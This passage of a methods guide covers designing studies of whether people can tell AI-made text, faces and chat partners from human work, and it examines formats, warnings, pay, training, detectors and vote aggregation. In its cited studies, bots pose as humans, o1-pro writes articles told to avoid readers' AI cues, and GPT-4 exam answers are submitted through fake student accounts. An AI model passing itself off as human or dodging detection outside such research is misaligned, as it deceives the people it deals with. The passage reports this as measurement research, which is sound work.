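Düvel and Kopiez argue that the format should also resemble the situation of interest. Their example is a study in which 177 people heard six guitar excerpts, each recorded both from an original amplifier and from a digital simulation, and judged one recording at a time. Someone who hears a guitar on a record has no second version to compare it with, and neither does an employer who reads a cover letter. Forced choice needs slightly fewer participants to find the same effect, and it is better for testing a claim that no one can tell the difference because it gives judges their best chance. Single items are better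 for estimating how often people will misjudge in practice.

### One conversation partner or two

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with one partner, a person or a bot, and then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one. The bots ran on several language models and were given invented life stories and the local weather and news. Some were designed to make spelling mistakes, and some to leave the chat if they were "offended".

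Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of games overall, 60% when the partner was a bot and 73% when it was a person. Counting a correctly identified bot as a hit, their hit rate was 60% and their false alarm rate 27%, which gives an advantage of 33 points and a d′ of about 0.9, with a slight lean towards answering "human". The 68% is less informative because it also depends on the share of partners that were bots. The three figures imply that this share was roughly two in five. If it had been nine in ten, the same players would have been right only 61% of the time.

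Jannai and colleagues found that pretending to be a bot was a popular strategy among human players, so some of the 27% were people trying to be mistaken for machines. The figure would probably have been lower if the human players had all talked normally.

Jannai and colleagues compare their 68% with the 70% in Turing's prediction, and they point out that their chats lasted two minutes, not the five Turing had in mind. Turing's interrogator also questions two partners instead of one. In that forced choice, the players' d′ of 0.9 corresponds to about 73%, so they would have scored above Turing's 70% even without the extra three minutes.

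Jones and Bergen give two reasons why a third party makes the interrogator's task easier. The interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of relying on a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, and so can't mistakenly judge both to be human. In earlier three-party tests by other researchers, interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

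Judges' expectations matter when they have only one partner. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 of 6,845 games because the interrogator had met only AIs in the previous three, often since no other people were online. Player feedback suggested that these interrogators had come to expect a machine. If judges learn or guess the mix of AI and human items during a test, their thresholds will move, so an evaluator should tell all judges the same thing about the mix and report what it was.

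The two-party format is closer to ordinary chats, in which people talk to one stranger at a time. It also removes the influence of the third player, which is partly why Jones and Bergen chose it for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). When an interrogator compares two witnesses, a machine can win because the human witness gives dull or odd answers. A three-party test should therefore use many different human witnesses, so that the result does not depend on a few unconvincing ones.

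### Warning people that AI may be involved

Kober and colleagues (2026), whose study is in the review by Ramos, measured how a warning affected people's ability to identify a chatbot. Their 21 participants, all women, had text conversations with an AI and with a human experimenter. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

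The difference is large, but a sample of 21 is small. Ramos's method gives 95% intervals of roughly 65% to 95% with the warning and 32% to 71% without it. The warning probably helped, but the study is too small to tell precisely how much.

A warning can help judges more in a conversation than with a finished text, because a person who suspects a chatbot can draw out new evidence by asking it awkward questions, while a suspicious reader of an essay can only look more closely at the same text. This is a reason not to apply Kober's figures to articles or photographs.

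Accuracy can also fall close to 50% without any loss of sensitivity. If unbiased judges are right 85% of the time on single items, their d′ is about 2.1. Suppose people without a warning have the same d′ but answer "AI" only when the signs are overwhelming, so they identify 7% of the AI partners and almost never mistake a human for an AI. If half of the partners are AI, their accuracy is 54%. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether Kober's unwarned participants missed the signs or saw them and still assumed they were talking to a person.

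Warnings can make people doubt genuine material too. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a general notice about deepfakes made viewers disbelieve the accompanying clips, whether real or fake. In signal detection terms, such a notice lowers the threshold for calling a clip fake and leaves sensitivity unchanged. If an evaluator counts only the fakes that viewers catch, the notice will seem to have improved detection.

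Lewis and colleagues also tested a specific warning. They told 365 UK adults that at least one of five clips of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, and asked which. Only 21.6% chose the fake and nothing else, but nearly half of the viewers chose more than one clip. Those who chose a single clip must therefore have been right about 40% of the time, twice the 20% expected from guessing. Even so, the warning did not make the fake easy to find.

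Telling people about AI can change how they feel about it as well as how well they spot it. The University of Freiburg has described two online studies in which 492 participants answered personal questions and received replies from a person or a language model. Participants felt close to the AI, especially when they did not know it was AI. Evaluators who want to know how users will respond to a chatbot should therefore warn test users that it is AI only if it will be labelled as AI in use.

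### When nobody asks people to look

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of unprompted exposure, reported in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. In summer 2023, they used GPT-4 to answer take-home exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading and submitted the answers, unedited, through fake student accounts. The markers received 63 AI submissions among 1,134 real ones and did not know a study was under way.

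Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, about 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The AI submissions scored on average half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these numbers are only of historical interest. Planting items of known authorship in people's normal work is still the cleanest way to measure a hit rate without alerting anyone.

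The markers were closer to judges given a general warning about AI than to judges who had never thought about it. The department had told them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course and references that did not support the claim. Chatbots were in the news every day, and some markers ran suspicious answers through online detectors.

A flag also requires more than a suspicion, because it can start a misconduct case against a student. The university lecturers in Ramos's review, whom researchers had asked to look for AI text, recognised 57% of it and wrongly suspected 36% of the human excerpts, a d′ of about 0.5. If the Reading markers had the same d′ and flagged 6% of the AI submissions, they would have wrongly flagged about 2% of the honest ones. So the ninefold difference in hit rates doesn't show that the markers were worse at detecting AI text,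 since they may have wanted to be surer before they acted.

Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the real students had used AI, and nobody knows which. The number of real submissions that markers flagged therefore doesn't give a false alarm rate, since some of those flags may have been correct. To measure that rate, an evaluator would also have to plant scripts that people had written under supervision.

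Later accounts of real marking tend to lack planted scripts of either kind. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays*, teaching assistants reported essays that read like a postgraduate's work in one part and a first-year student's in another. Results from a software detector suggested that about a fifth of the class had used AI. The teaching assistants' reports show what makes markers suspicious, but neither their suspicions nor the detector's scores establish who wrote the essays.

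People also mention AI without being asked in online reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 reviews of three stars or fewer for 78 Amazon bestsellers. Overall, 4.4% suggested that an AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), 5.7% for gardening books and 1.0% for books about programming languages.

Some of these reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Concrete evidence played a large part for the gardening books, although their subject has nothing to do with AI. Some books in the sample came out before 2023, so they could hardly contain ChatGPT's writing, even if readers suspected it.

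The percentages are also shares of critical reviews, which few readers write. The researcher collected the critical reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and added extra one-star reviews. A reader who noticed the AI and liked the book anyway would not be in the sample. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. The numbers can help track how suspicion spreads, but a publisher can't use them to estimate how many readers notice AI text.

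### Measuring what people noticed

People may suspect that a text is AI-written and say nothing. An exam marker may lack proof, a reader may not care who wrote a gardening book, and a chat partner may think it rude to ask. When researchers post AI comments on Reddit without telling anyone, users who suspect a bot can just scroll on. An evaluator who wants to know what people noticed therefore has to ask them afterwards.

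A direct question such as "Did you realise that an AI wrote this?" will draw a yes from people who hadn't thought of it until they heard the question. Lewis and colleagues instead asked viewers whether they had found anything "out of the ordinary". Those who said yes then named the clip and explained what had seemed odd.

Lewis and colleagues showed 354 people the Tom Cruise deepfake with four genuine clips and no warning, and 32.9% reported something out of the ordinary. Of another 361 people shown five genuine clips, 34.1% did so. People who saw the deepfake were therefore no more likely to report something odd than people who saw only genuine clips. Without the second group, the first result would have suggested that a third of viewers had sensed the fake.

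A control group like this allows a simple correction. Let s be the share of viewers who really notice the AI item, and assume that everyone else reports something odd at the control group's rate b. The share of exposed viewers who report something is then

a = s + (1 − s) × b, and so s = (a − b) / (1 − b).

If 45% of exposed viewers and 34% of the control group reported something, about 17% of exposed viewers would really have noticed. For the Tom Cruise clip the estimate is zero, though with groups of this size the true share could be as high as about 9%.

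The evaluator should start with an open question, then ask which item seemed odd and why, and mention AI only at the end. Any other measurements, such as how much people liked the item or whether they believed it, have to come before these questions. Each person can take part only once, because the questions alert them to what is being tested. Participants should learn the truth at the end, as Lewis's viewers did.

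### When AI work is rare

Most tests contain equal numbers of AI and human items, while in many real settings one kind is far more common. This changes how much an accusation is worth. If a share π of all items is AI work, the share of accusations that are correct is

π × hit rate / [π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate].

Russell and colleagues found that readers who often write with AI correctly flagged 92.7% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. For readers who do not write with AI, the rates were 56.7% and 52.5%. If 100 of 10,000 articles were by AI, a reader who often writes with AI would flag 93 of them along with 327 human articles, and would be right about 22% of the time. A reader who does not write with AI would flag 57 AI articles and about 5,200 human ones, and would be right about 1% of the time.

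| Share of articles by AI | Correct accusations, readers who often write with AI | Correct accusations, readers who do not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 52% |
| 10% | 76% | 11% |
| 1% | 22% | 1% |

For the readers who don't write with AI, the share of accusations that are correct is barely higher than the share of articles written by AI, so their accusations add almost no information. Lewis and colleagues derive the same result for video, showing that if viewers detect fakes no better than chance, a clip they believe is fake is no more likely to be fake than a clip picked at random.

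When AI work is rare, a low false alarm rate matters more than a high hit rate. Across all five batches of articles, one of Russell's frequent users caught three in five of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Another caught 97% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. If 1% of articles were by AI, 23% of the first reader's accusations would be correct, compared with 13% of the second's.

These calculations assume that readers keep the same threshold when AI work is rare, but sensible readers would raise it. The frequent users' average rates give a d′ of about 3.3. If they demanded enough evidence to accuse only one honest writer in a thousand, the theory predicts that they would still catch about 58% of the AI articles and that 85% of their accusations would be correct. This prediction is optimistic because it relies on the far ends of the bell curves, where there are few data. Still,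 it suggests that reviewers will make more accurate accusations if an editor tells them how rare AI submissions are.

A panel that raises no false alarms in a test may still be unsafe. The majority vote of Russell's five frequent users flagged none of the 150 human articles they saw, but with so few articles, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2%. At that rate, if 1% of articles were by AI, only a third of the panel's accusations would be right. For nine in ten to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show a rate that low, the panel would need to judge some 2,700 human articles without a mistake, which would cost about $27,000 at $2 per article and reader.

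Software can judge that many texts cheaply. At the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon on wholly AI-written texts, about 99% of the texts it flagged as AI-written would be flagged correctly, even if only 1% of all texts were by AI. The figure would be lower for human ideas in AI-polished prose, which the models were worse at recognising.

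## Setting pay, practice and tools for the judges

People judge better when an evaluator pays them bonuses for right answers, trains them on examples whose source is known, and gives them tools such as automatic detectors. A claim that no one can tell AI work from human work needs judges who have all three, because someone with a strong reason to look will use whatever helps. If the aim is only to warn the public that they may not notice the difference, the judges should have as much motivation, training and equipment as the public has, which is usually not much.

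### Paying for right answers

Flat pay is a fee for finishing the task, whatever the judge answers. An accuracy bonus adds money for right answers. Real stakes are what people could lose outside a test, such as savings they might transfer to a caller using a cloned voice.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI help, found 41 that mentioned only a base payment and 47 that also mentioned a bonus. Some participants got their bonuses for finishing a survey or by luck, regardless of accuracy. A reported bonus therefore doesn't prove that the judges had an incentive to be accurate.

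There is little evidence on whether money helps people spot AI output. In the main experiment, from *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021), 210 online participants each watched 16 short videos, knowing that half were deepfakes. Everybody received £2.50. One group could also win £3 if their verdict on one randomly chosen video was right, a second group read a warning about the harm that deepfakes do, and a third got neither. The groups averaged 9.24, 9.34 and 9.11 right answers out of 16, respectively.

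The 95% interval for the effect of the bonus runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points, so a large gain is unlikely. But the bonus was small. One more right answer raised a participant's expected winnings by £3/16, or 19 pence. More than three quarters of the participants also rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, with or without a bonus. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people failed to spot the deepfakes because they lacked the ability rather than the motivation, though they accept that conscientious volunteers left little room for improvement. Their experiment didn't measure how much harder people look when their own savings are at risk.

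More recent experiments have paid people bonuses on related tasks, with modest results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts were 68.9% accurate with a bonus and 67.3% accurate without one. The bonus seemed to help on harder items, but that result was barely significant. *ChatBench* (2025) describes two pilot studies in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot. The pilot with a small bonus had the higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons on maths questions.

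In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,400 people on genuine photographs, some of which had misleading captions. Most participants first had a short lesson in reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared. Some then earned money or a badge for searching, and others for judging a post correctly. At first, only money for searching helped significantly, by 0.3 points on a scale from −4 to 4. A week later, with no rewards on offer, people who had earned rewards for right answers did best, by about a quarter of a point.

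That later gain may come partly from memory. Four of the six posts in the second round were repeated from the first, and the participants rewarded for right answers had learned immediately whether they were right. The study also used real photographs, so it provides little evidence about AI images.

A bonus is still worth paying when the claim is that no one can tell AI output from human work, because it removes the objection that the judges did not try. The evaluator should expect it to raise accuracy by a few points at most with online participants.

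### Payment rules that change the answers

If AI items are rare and every correct verdict earns the same bonus, a judge who can't tell the items apart earns the most by always answering "human". Using equal numbers of AI and human items avoids this problem, but that mix is unrealistic for a gatekeeper such as an examiner.

To imitate a gatekeeper's stakes, the evaluator can pay an amount B for each AI item that the judge catches and deduct an amount L for each false accusation. A judge who thinks that an item has a probability p of being AI work expects to earn

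pB − (1 − p)L

by accusing, which is above zero when

p > L / (B + L).

If a judge loses nine times as much for a false accusation as they earn for a correct one, they maximize their expected pay by accusing only when they are more than 90% sure.

All-or-nothing bonuses are riskier. One study in the *Incentive-Tuning* review paid $1 for taking part and $5 more for accuracy above 65%. On a 16-item test, someone guessing would have about a one in ten chance of winning that bonus, and a judge who felt sure they had already missed it would have no reason to keep trying.

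Judges also look for shortcuts. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues describe a game from the era of GPT-2, an early language model. Students read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a machine had taken over from the human author. They earned five points for choosing the exact sentence, fewer for a later one and none for an earlier one. Some students discovered that always choosing the last sentence earned points without effort, and the researchers had to filter out the suspicious answers.

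Köbis and colleagues paid a 50 pence bonus to participants who estimated their own score to within one video, but announced it only after participants had judged the last video. Had participants known in advance, they could have tried to win the bonus by flipping a coin for every video and predicting eight right answers.

### Explanations and attention checks

Evaluators can also guard against careless answers without paying more. Köbis and colleagues asked participants a question about the content of each video, and they answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, so they were evidently watching.

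Requiring judges to explain their verdicts makes them work harder, because they have to find something in the item to write about. Zhao and colleagues asked for an explanation after every choice, as Russell and colleagues did with their freelance readers. The evaluator should require one for both verdicts. If only "AI" needs an explanation, judges will lean towards "human" because it is easier.

Judges' explanations are weaker evidence of how they decided. Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons that human and GPT-5 interrogators gave with the features of the text that predicted their choices. People's reasons matched those features fairly well, but GPT-5's matched only in part.

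Online participants can also have a chatbot write their explanations or do the whole task. *Artificial Effort* (2026) suggests that a participant who doesn't respond to pay may be a machine. Across 23 language models, average accuracy on cognitive tasks was 68.6% when the instructions promised money and 68.1% when they did not. This is a poor check for detection tests, because the real people in the deepfake experiment did not respond to pay either.

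### Giving the human side a reason to try

Human authors and chat partners also need a reason to try, because a machine seems more human when compared with a bored person who types one-word replies. Wellyanto and colleagues gave players a reason in their game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a friend from an impersonator. Each round of their human-only study had a $10 prize. If the interrogator guessed right, the interrogator and the real friend got $5 each. Otherwise, the impersonator got all $10. Players who won no rounds received nothing.

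With this split, the real friend loses money by being unconvincing. In the online game *Human or Not?*, by contrast, many players pretended to be bots for fun, which raised the false alarm rate. But people who are trying to prove who they are may write differently from people who are just chatting, so a prize like this suits a test of whether judges can tell two people apart when both sides do their best.

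For essays, stories or pictures, the evaluator should offer the rewards people normally get for such work. People paid a flat fee per piece will probably hurry. If the claim is about commissioned work, a prize for the best piece, or the possibility of another commission, would be closer to normal conditions.

### Practice with known examples

The clearest recent success in training judges comes from the Australian National University. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 45 people trained got better at the task. In one test, participants had to pick out an AI face shown with two real ones. *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues) reports that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%.

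Guessing would be right 33% of the time on this task, so the participants started barely above chance. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to about 1.65. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity, judging one face at a time, would be right about 55% of the time at first and about 80% by the end.

The training Yildirim describes had six blocks of 96 trials. In each trial, participants learned whether a face was real or AI-generated and then rated it on qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness and memorability. The researchers did not explain how these qualities would help participants tell the faces apart. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones but less distinctive, while untrained people often assume that an odd-looking face is AI-generated.

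Dawel and colleagues tested participants on faces that the training had not used. A control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out familiarity with the test as the cause of the improvement. The training also worked online and with Canadian participants. UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that the Canadians improved by nearly 30% in under an hour. That is well short of a doubling, so the figure presumably comes from a different measure.

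Other attempts to train people have had mixed results:

| Training | What learners got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian study, faces | 576 trials with the answers given | 40% to 80% right, picking one face of three |
| Gray and colleagues, faces | Five minutes on visible faults | Afterwards, 51% for ordinary participants and 64% for super-recognisers |
| 184 online participants, faces | One short session | Gain of 3.7 percentage points |
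| Evaluators of GPT-3's text | Training in detection | Only about 55% right |
| Students with flat course credit, GPT-2-era text | Answers after every round | No improvement |
| Students with credit for their score, GPT-2-era text | Answers after every round and a detailed guide | Improved with practice |

The faces in the first two rows came from the same generator, StyleGAN3, so the generator can't explain why one result is so much better. The amount and kind of training differed. The tests also differed, which makes the scores hard to compare exactly. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that the training by Gray and colleagues took five minutes. It pointed out faults such as misaligned teeth and mismatched earrings, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. Such faults help only with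 faces that have them. Symmetry and distinctiveness can be judged in every face, and the Australian participants had hundreds of labelled trials to learn how these differ between real and generated faces.

Short training may also just make people more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 participants, people became better at recognising AI faces but worse at recognising real ones.

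Trained judges' accuracy on text seems to depend heavily on which model wrote it. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained evaluators reached at most 71.4% on GPT-2 text, while those trained on GPT-3 text stayed near 55%. Both models are many years old. Russell's readers who used AI for writing were nearly always right about GPT-4o's articles without any feedback during the study, probably because they had seen so much AI text at work. This is better evidence for the value of long experience than for that of a short course.

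The last two rows of the table show that telling judges the answers is not always enough to improve their judgment. Both groups of students learned the true author of each sentence after every round, but only the group with score-based credit and a guide improved. Dugan and colleagues changed the credit and the guide together, so the effect of each is unknown. The groups also differed in practice time, since the group that improved needed 500 points for full credit, or about 240 rounds at the average score, while the other had to play for only half an hour.

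A trained judge represents the public only if the public gets the same training. An hour of training on StyleGAN3 faces makes a participant a specialist in those faces. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* says that the researchers don't yet know whether the skill carries over to other generators or how to make it last. It may not carry over to other media either, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that judging faces and judging voices are not one general skill.

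An evaluator who wants to know what ordinary viewers notice should therefore explain the task, check that participants understand it, and withhold the right answers until the end. Feedback during the test can make participants better judges than the people they represent. In an experiment that Köbis and colleagues cite, more than 15,000 people judged manipulated pictures with feedback after each round, and accuracy rose until it levelled off at 88%.

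Trained judges are the right choice for a bank that trains its fraud staff, or for a claim that no one can tell the AI output from human work. In both cases the evaluator should train the judges on output from the system being tested, test them on new items, and report their hit rate and false alarm rate before and after training.

### Judges with search engines and detectors

A judge with a tool can be much stronger than the same judge without it. An evaluator who offers bonuses has to consider tools anyway, because participants may use them in secret. *ChatBench* raises the concern that a bonus would tempt people to look up the answers on Google or ChatGPT. In a detection test, they might paste the text into a detector.

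Judges in a test should have the tools that the reference judge has in ordinary life. An insurance clerk can search for a suspicious photograph, so a test of insurance clerks should allow that. Such a search can find the original of a miscaptioned photograph but may find nothing for a newly generated picture. People receiving a phone call, by contrast, rarely have time to check anything.

When judges get a detector, the evaluator should test the person alone, the detector alone and both together. The combined result doesn't measure people's own ability if they always accept the detector's verdict, and it gets worse if they overrule the detector when it is right. Pay also affects how people use AI advice. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people classified images with such advice, and a bonus spread evenly over all images misdirected their effort. Accuracy improved when the bonus went to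 images where human input was most valuable. For AI detection, the equivalent might be texts that a person wrote and an AI polished, which are harder for software to classify.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran an independent test of detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI counterparts from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. One of their measures is the probability that a detector gives a random AI passage a higher score than a random human one, which is the detector's accuracy in a forced choice. It varied with the genre and the AI model:

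| Detector | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.8% | 100% |
| OriginalityAI | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 39.6% | 78.5% |

The old open-source detector was often worse than guessing, so "a detector failed to find any difference" means little without the detector's name and date. Jabarian and Imas capped the false alarm rate, adjusted each detector's threshold to stay below the cap, and counted the AI passages it missed. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. It also worked well on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that software had rewritten to look human, while the other two commercial detectors did poorly on both.

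These results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy a little. For some comparisons, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same passages they then used to score it. About half of the human passages were excerpts from novels published before 2000, whose style may be easier to tell from AI prose than a current student's or journalist's. The four AI models are also out of date.

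### Language models as judges

Hager and colleagues had software judge the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, and the format affected its accuracy, as it does for people. GPTZero was right 77.4% of the time when it classified one conversation at a time and 89.4% of the time when it judged pairs. Under simple signal detection theory, 77.4% on single items corresponds to about 86% in a forced choice between two, so most of the improvement comes from the format.

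"A language model" is also too vague a description of a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the pairs, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored below 50%, and GPT-3.5 scored only 40%. Giving Opus more computing effort made little difference. The strongest models came out after the chatbots they were judging, so their training data may have included output from such chatbots. A developer who wants to know whether software can recognise a new system's output should therefore repeat the test some months after the system's release.

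Zhao and colleagues explain why a machine's success at telling AI text from human text doesn't show that people notice the difference. A judge may score at chance because the two kinds of text are alike or because the judge misses a real difference. The machine's success rules out only the first explanation.

They tested this with two generations of models. The table gives the interrogators' d′:

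| Interrogator | Finding the AI's answer | Finding the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, against GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, against GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, against GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, against GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, people got worse at telling the answers apart while the AI interrogator got much better. GPT-5 correctly associated dense punctuation and redundancy with AI answers and typing errors with human ones, but people gave these signs much less weight. GPT-5's score refutes a company's claim that no one can tell its chatbot from a human, but not the claim that customers can't.

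People and software may rely on different signs, so one judge can't always replace another of similar accuracy. For example, the persona prompt that left GPTZero unaffected cut the human interrogators' accuracy from 69% to 40%. Software used as a cheap way to predict human verdicts has to make the same mistakes as people, not just match their average score.

A machine judge's failure to tell AI output from human work is not evidence that the two are indistinguishable. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the human's answer, it was reliably wrong, partly because it assumed the longer answer was the human's when longer answers usually came from the AI. Yet Zhao's simple statistical model separated GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98.3% accuracy.

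## Handling judges who disagree

In the hardest test that Russell and colleagues ran, the model o1-pro wrote 30 articles under instructions to avoid the signs of AI that their five skilled readers had described. One reader identified all 30 articles as AI-written and another identified none.

| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 23% | 67 points |
| 2 | 87% | 10% | 77 points |
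| 3 | 0% | 3% | −3 points |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 5 | 93% | 0% | 93 points |
| Mean of the five | 74% | 7% | 67 points |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Someone could quote several of these numbers as "the" human result, but they measure different things. The mean of 74% is the chance that one of these readers, picked at random, catches a randomly chosen AI article. It suits a magazine that sends each submission to a single reader, although no reader scored close to 74%. The majority vote suits a magazine that sends every submission to all five. Reader 4's result is enough to refute the claim that no one can tell these articles from human ones, and reader 3's shows how badly a magazine could do if it happened to hire only that reader. A magazine that has the resources to double-check might investigate whenever any reader is suspicious. It would catch every AI article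 but also question between 7 and 11 of the 30 human ones, depending on how much the readers' false alarms overlap.

Reader 3 caught 100% of Claude's articles and 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but did badly on o1-pro's, which used contractions and slang that the reader took as signs of a human author. None of reader 3's explanations mentioned formality in the earlier two batches, but 83% did in the o1-pro batch. One wrong rule ruined a good judge's results, which the average doesn't show.

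### What a majority vote adds

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how the accuracy of a vote depends on the number of voters. Suppose that an odd number n of judges are each right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

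| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 41% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 101 people are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time, so output that fools most individuals may not fool a crowd. A developer who reports that individual judges are right 55% of the time has good evidence about people who decide alone, such as someone answering the phone, but poor evidence about a website that pools reports from hundreds of users.

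The errors of Russell's five readers were close to independent. Given each reader's hit rate on the 30 hardest articles, a majority vote would catch about 29 (97%) if their errors were independent, and it caught all 30. The readers also looked for different things. Only reader 1 noticed that most of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah. Reader 4 concentrated on how an article flowed, and reader 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural. The panel's only miss in 300 articles came when the three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure all found too little evidence in either.

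### When the crowd shares a mistake

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even secret votes are rarely statistically independent, because voters share evidence and ways of thinking. People judging AI text often share a false belief about how machines write.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied the cues people use to judge whether AI wrote a profile of the kind posted on dating, job and home-rental sites. The profiles came from humans and GPT-3-era language models, and participants' accuracy was close to chance. They took first-person pronouns and family stories as signs of a human author, although both were equally common in AI profiles. They were also more likely to suspect AI when a profile had grammatical errors,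 which were more common in human profiles.

The researchers then trained software on these verdicts and used it to select AI profiles that people would probably take for human. New participants called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. If each selected profile convinced 65.7% of its readers, a majority vote of five readers would call it human 78% of the time and a majority vote of 101 would do so almost every time, so adding judges would make the wrong verdict more likely.

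Most judges can be wrong about some items even if their average accuracy is above 50%. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six historical paintings, each with an AI counterpart, and asked them to pick out the AI image. Participants were right 54.9% of the time. If they had judged independently and been equally accurate on every pair, their majority vote would have been right about 96% of the time. But on two pairs, 60.1% and 67.4% of them mistook the human painting for the AI image (in the second case, apparently Grant Wood's *American Gothic*). The majority vote was clearly right on three pairs, wrong on two and close to a tie on the last. As the number of judges grows, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches the share of items on which most people are right, which can be far below 100%.

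People who discuss an item influence each other, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, warns that social influence can amplify shared errors. But discussion, unlike a vote, lets one person who finds the original photograph settle the matter for everyone. Both effects seem to occur on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people decide together whether pictures, clips and recordings are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) compared the forum's collective verdicts with the truth for 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer. The forum was right about 72% of them. It caught 80% of the AI items and wrongly suspected 33% of the real ones, an advantage of 47 points.

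Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons cited a check on where an item came from, but 21% of the automatic summaries of whole discussions did. Such evidence apparently gets noticed, though Elmas could not test whether it made verdicts more accurate, because most of the summaries covered posts with no confirmed answer. Discussion did not remove the members' shared suspicion, and over the year Elmas studied, they became more likely to call real posts AI.

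Elmas also took majority votes among the comments that gave reasons. The vote was right on 9 of 20 posts with three such comments, and on 23 of 27 with four or more. A single commenter was right about two times in three, but 20 posts are too few to show that three commenters do worse. Posts that attract more explanations may also be easier to judge, which could explain some of the higher accuracy with four or more comments.

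### Measuring agreement

An evaluator can measure how far judges agree without knowing who made the items. The raw percentage is misleading, since two people who toss coins agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. Suppose two judges each classify the same 100 texts:

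| | Judge B says "AI" | Judge B says "human" |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A says "AI"** | 40 | 10 |
| **Judge A says "human"** | 20 | 30 |

Judges A and B agree on 70 of 100 texts. Judge A says "AI" for 50% of the texts and judge B for 60%, so by chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Two people who labelled comments for Elmas agreed on whether a comment was about the item in 147 of 150 cases (98%), but kappa was 0.86. Nearly all the comments were about the item, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement.

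*Krippendorff's alpha* works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance disagreement by drawing pairs at random from all the judges' answers. The two judges above gave 110 "AI" answers and 90 "human" ones, so a random pair would differ 49.7% of the time. They actually differed on 30% of the texts, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.497, or about 0.40 again. Alpha also handles large panels, judges who skip some items, and ratings on a scale.

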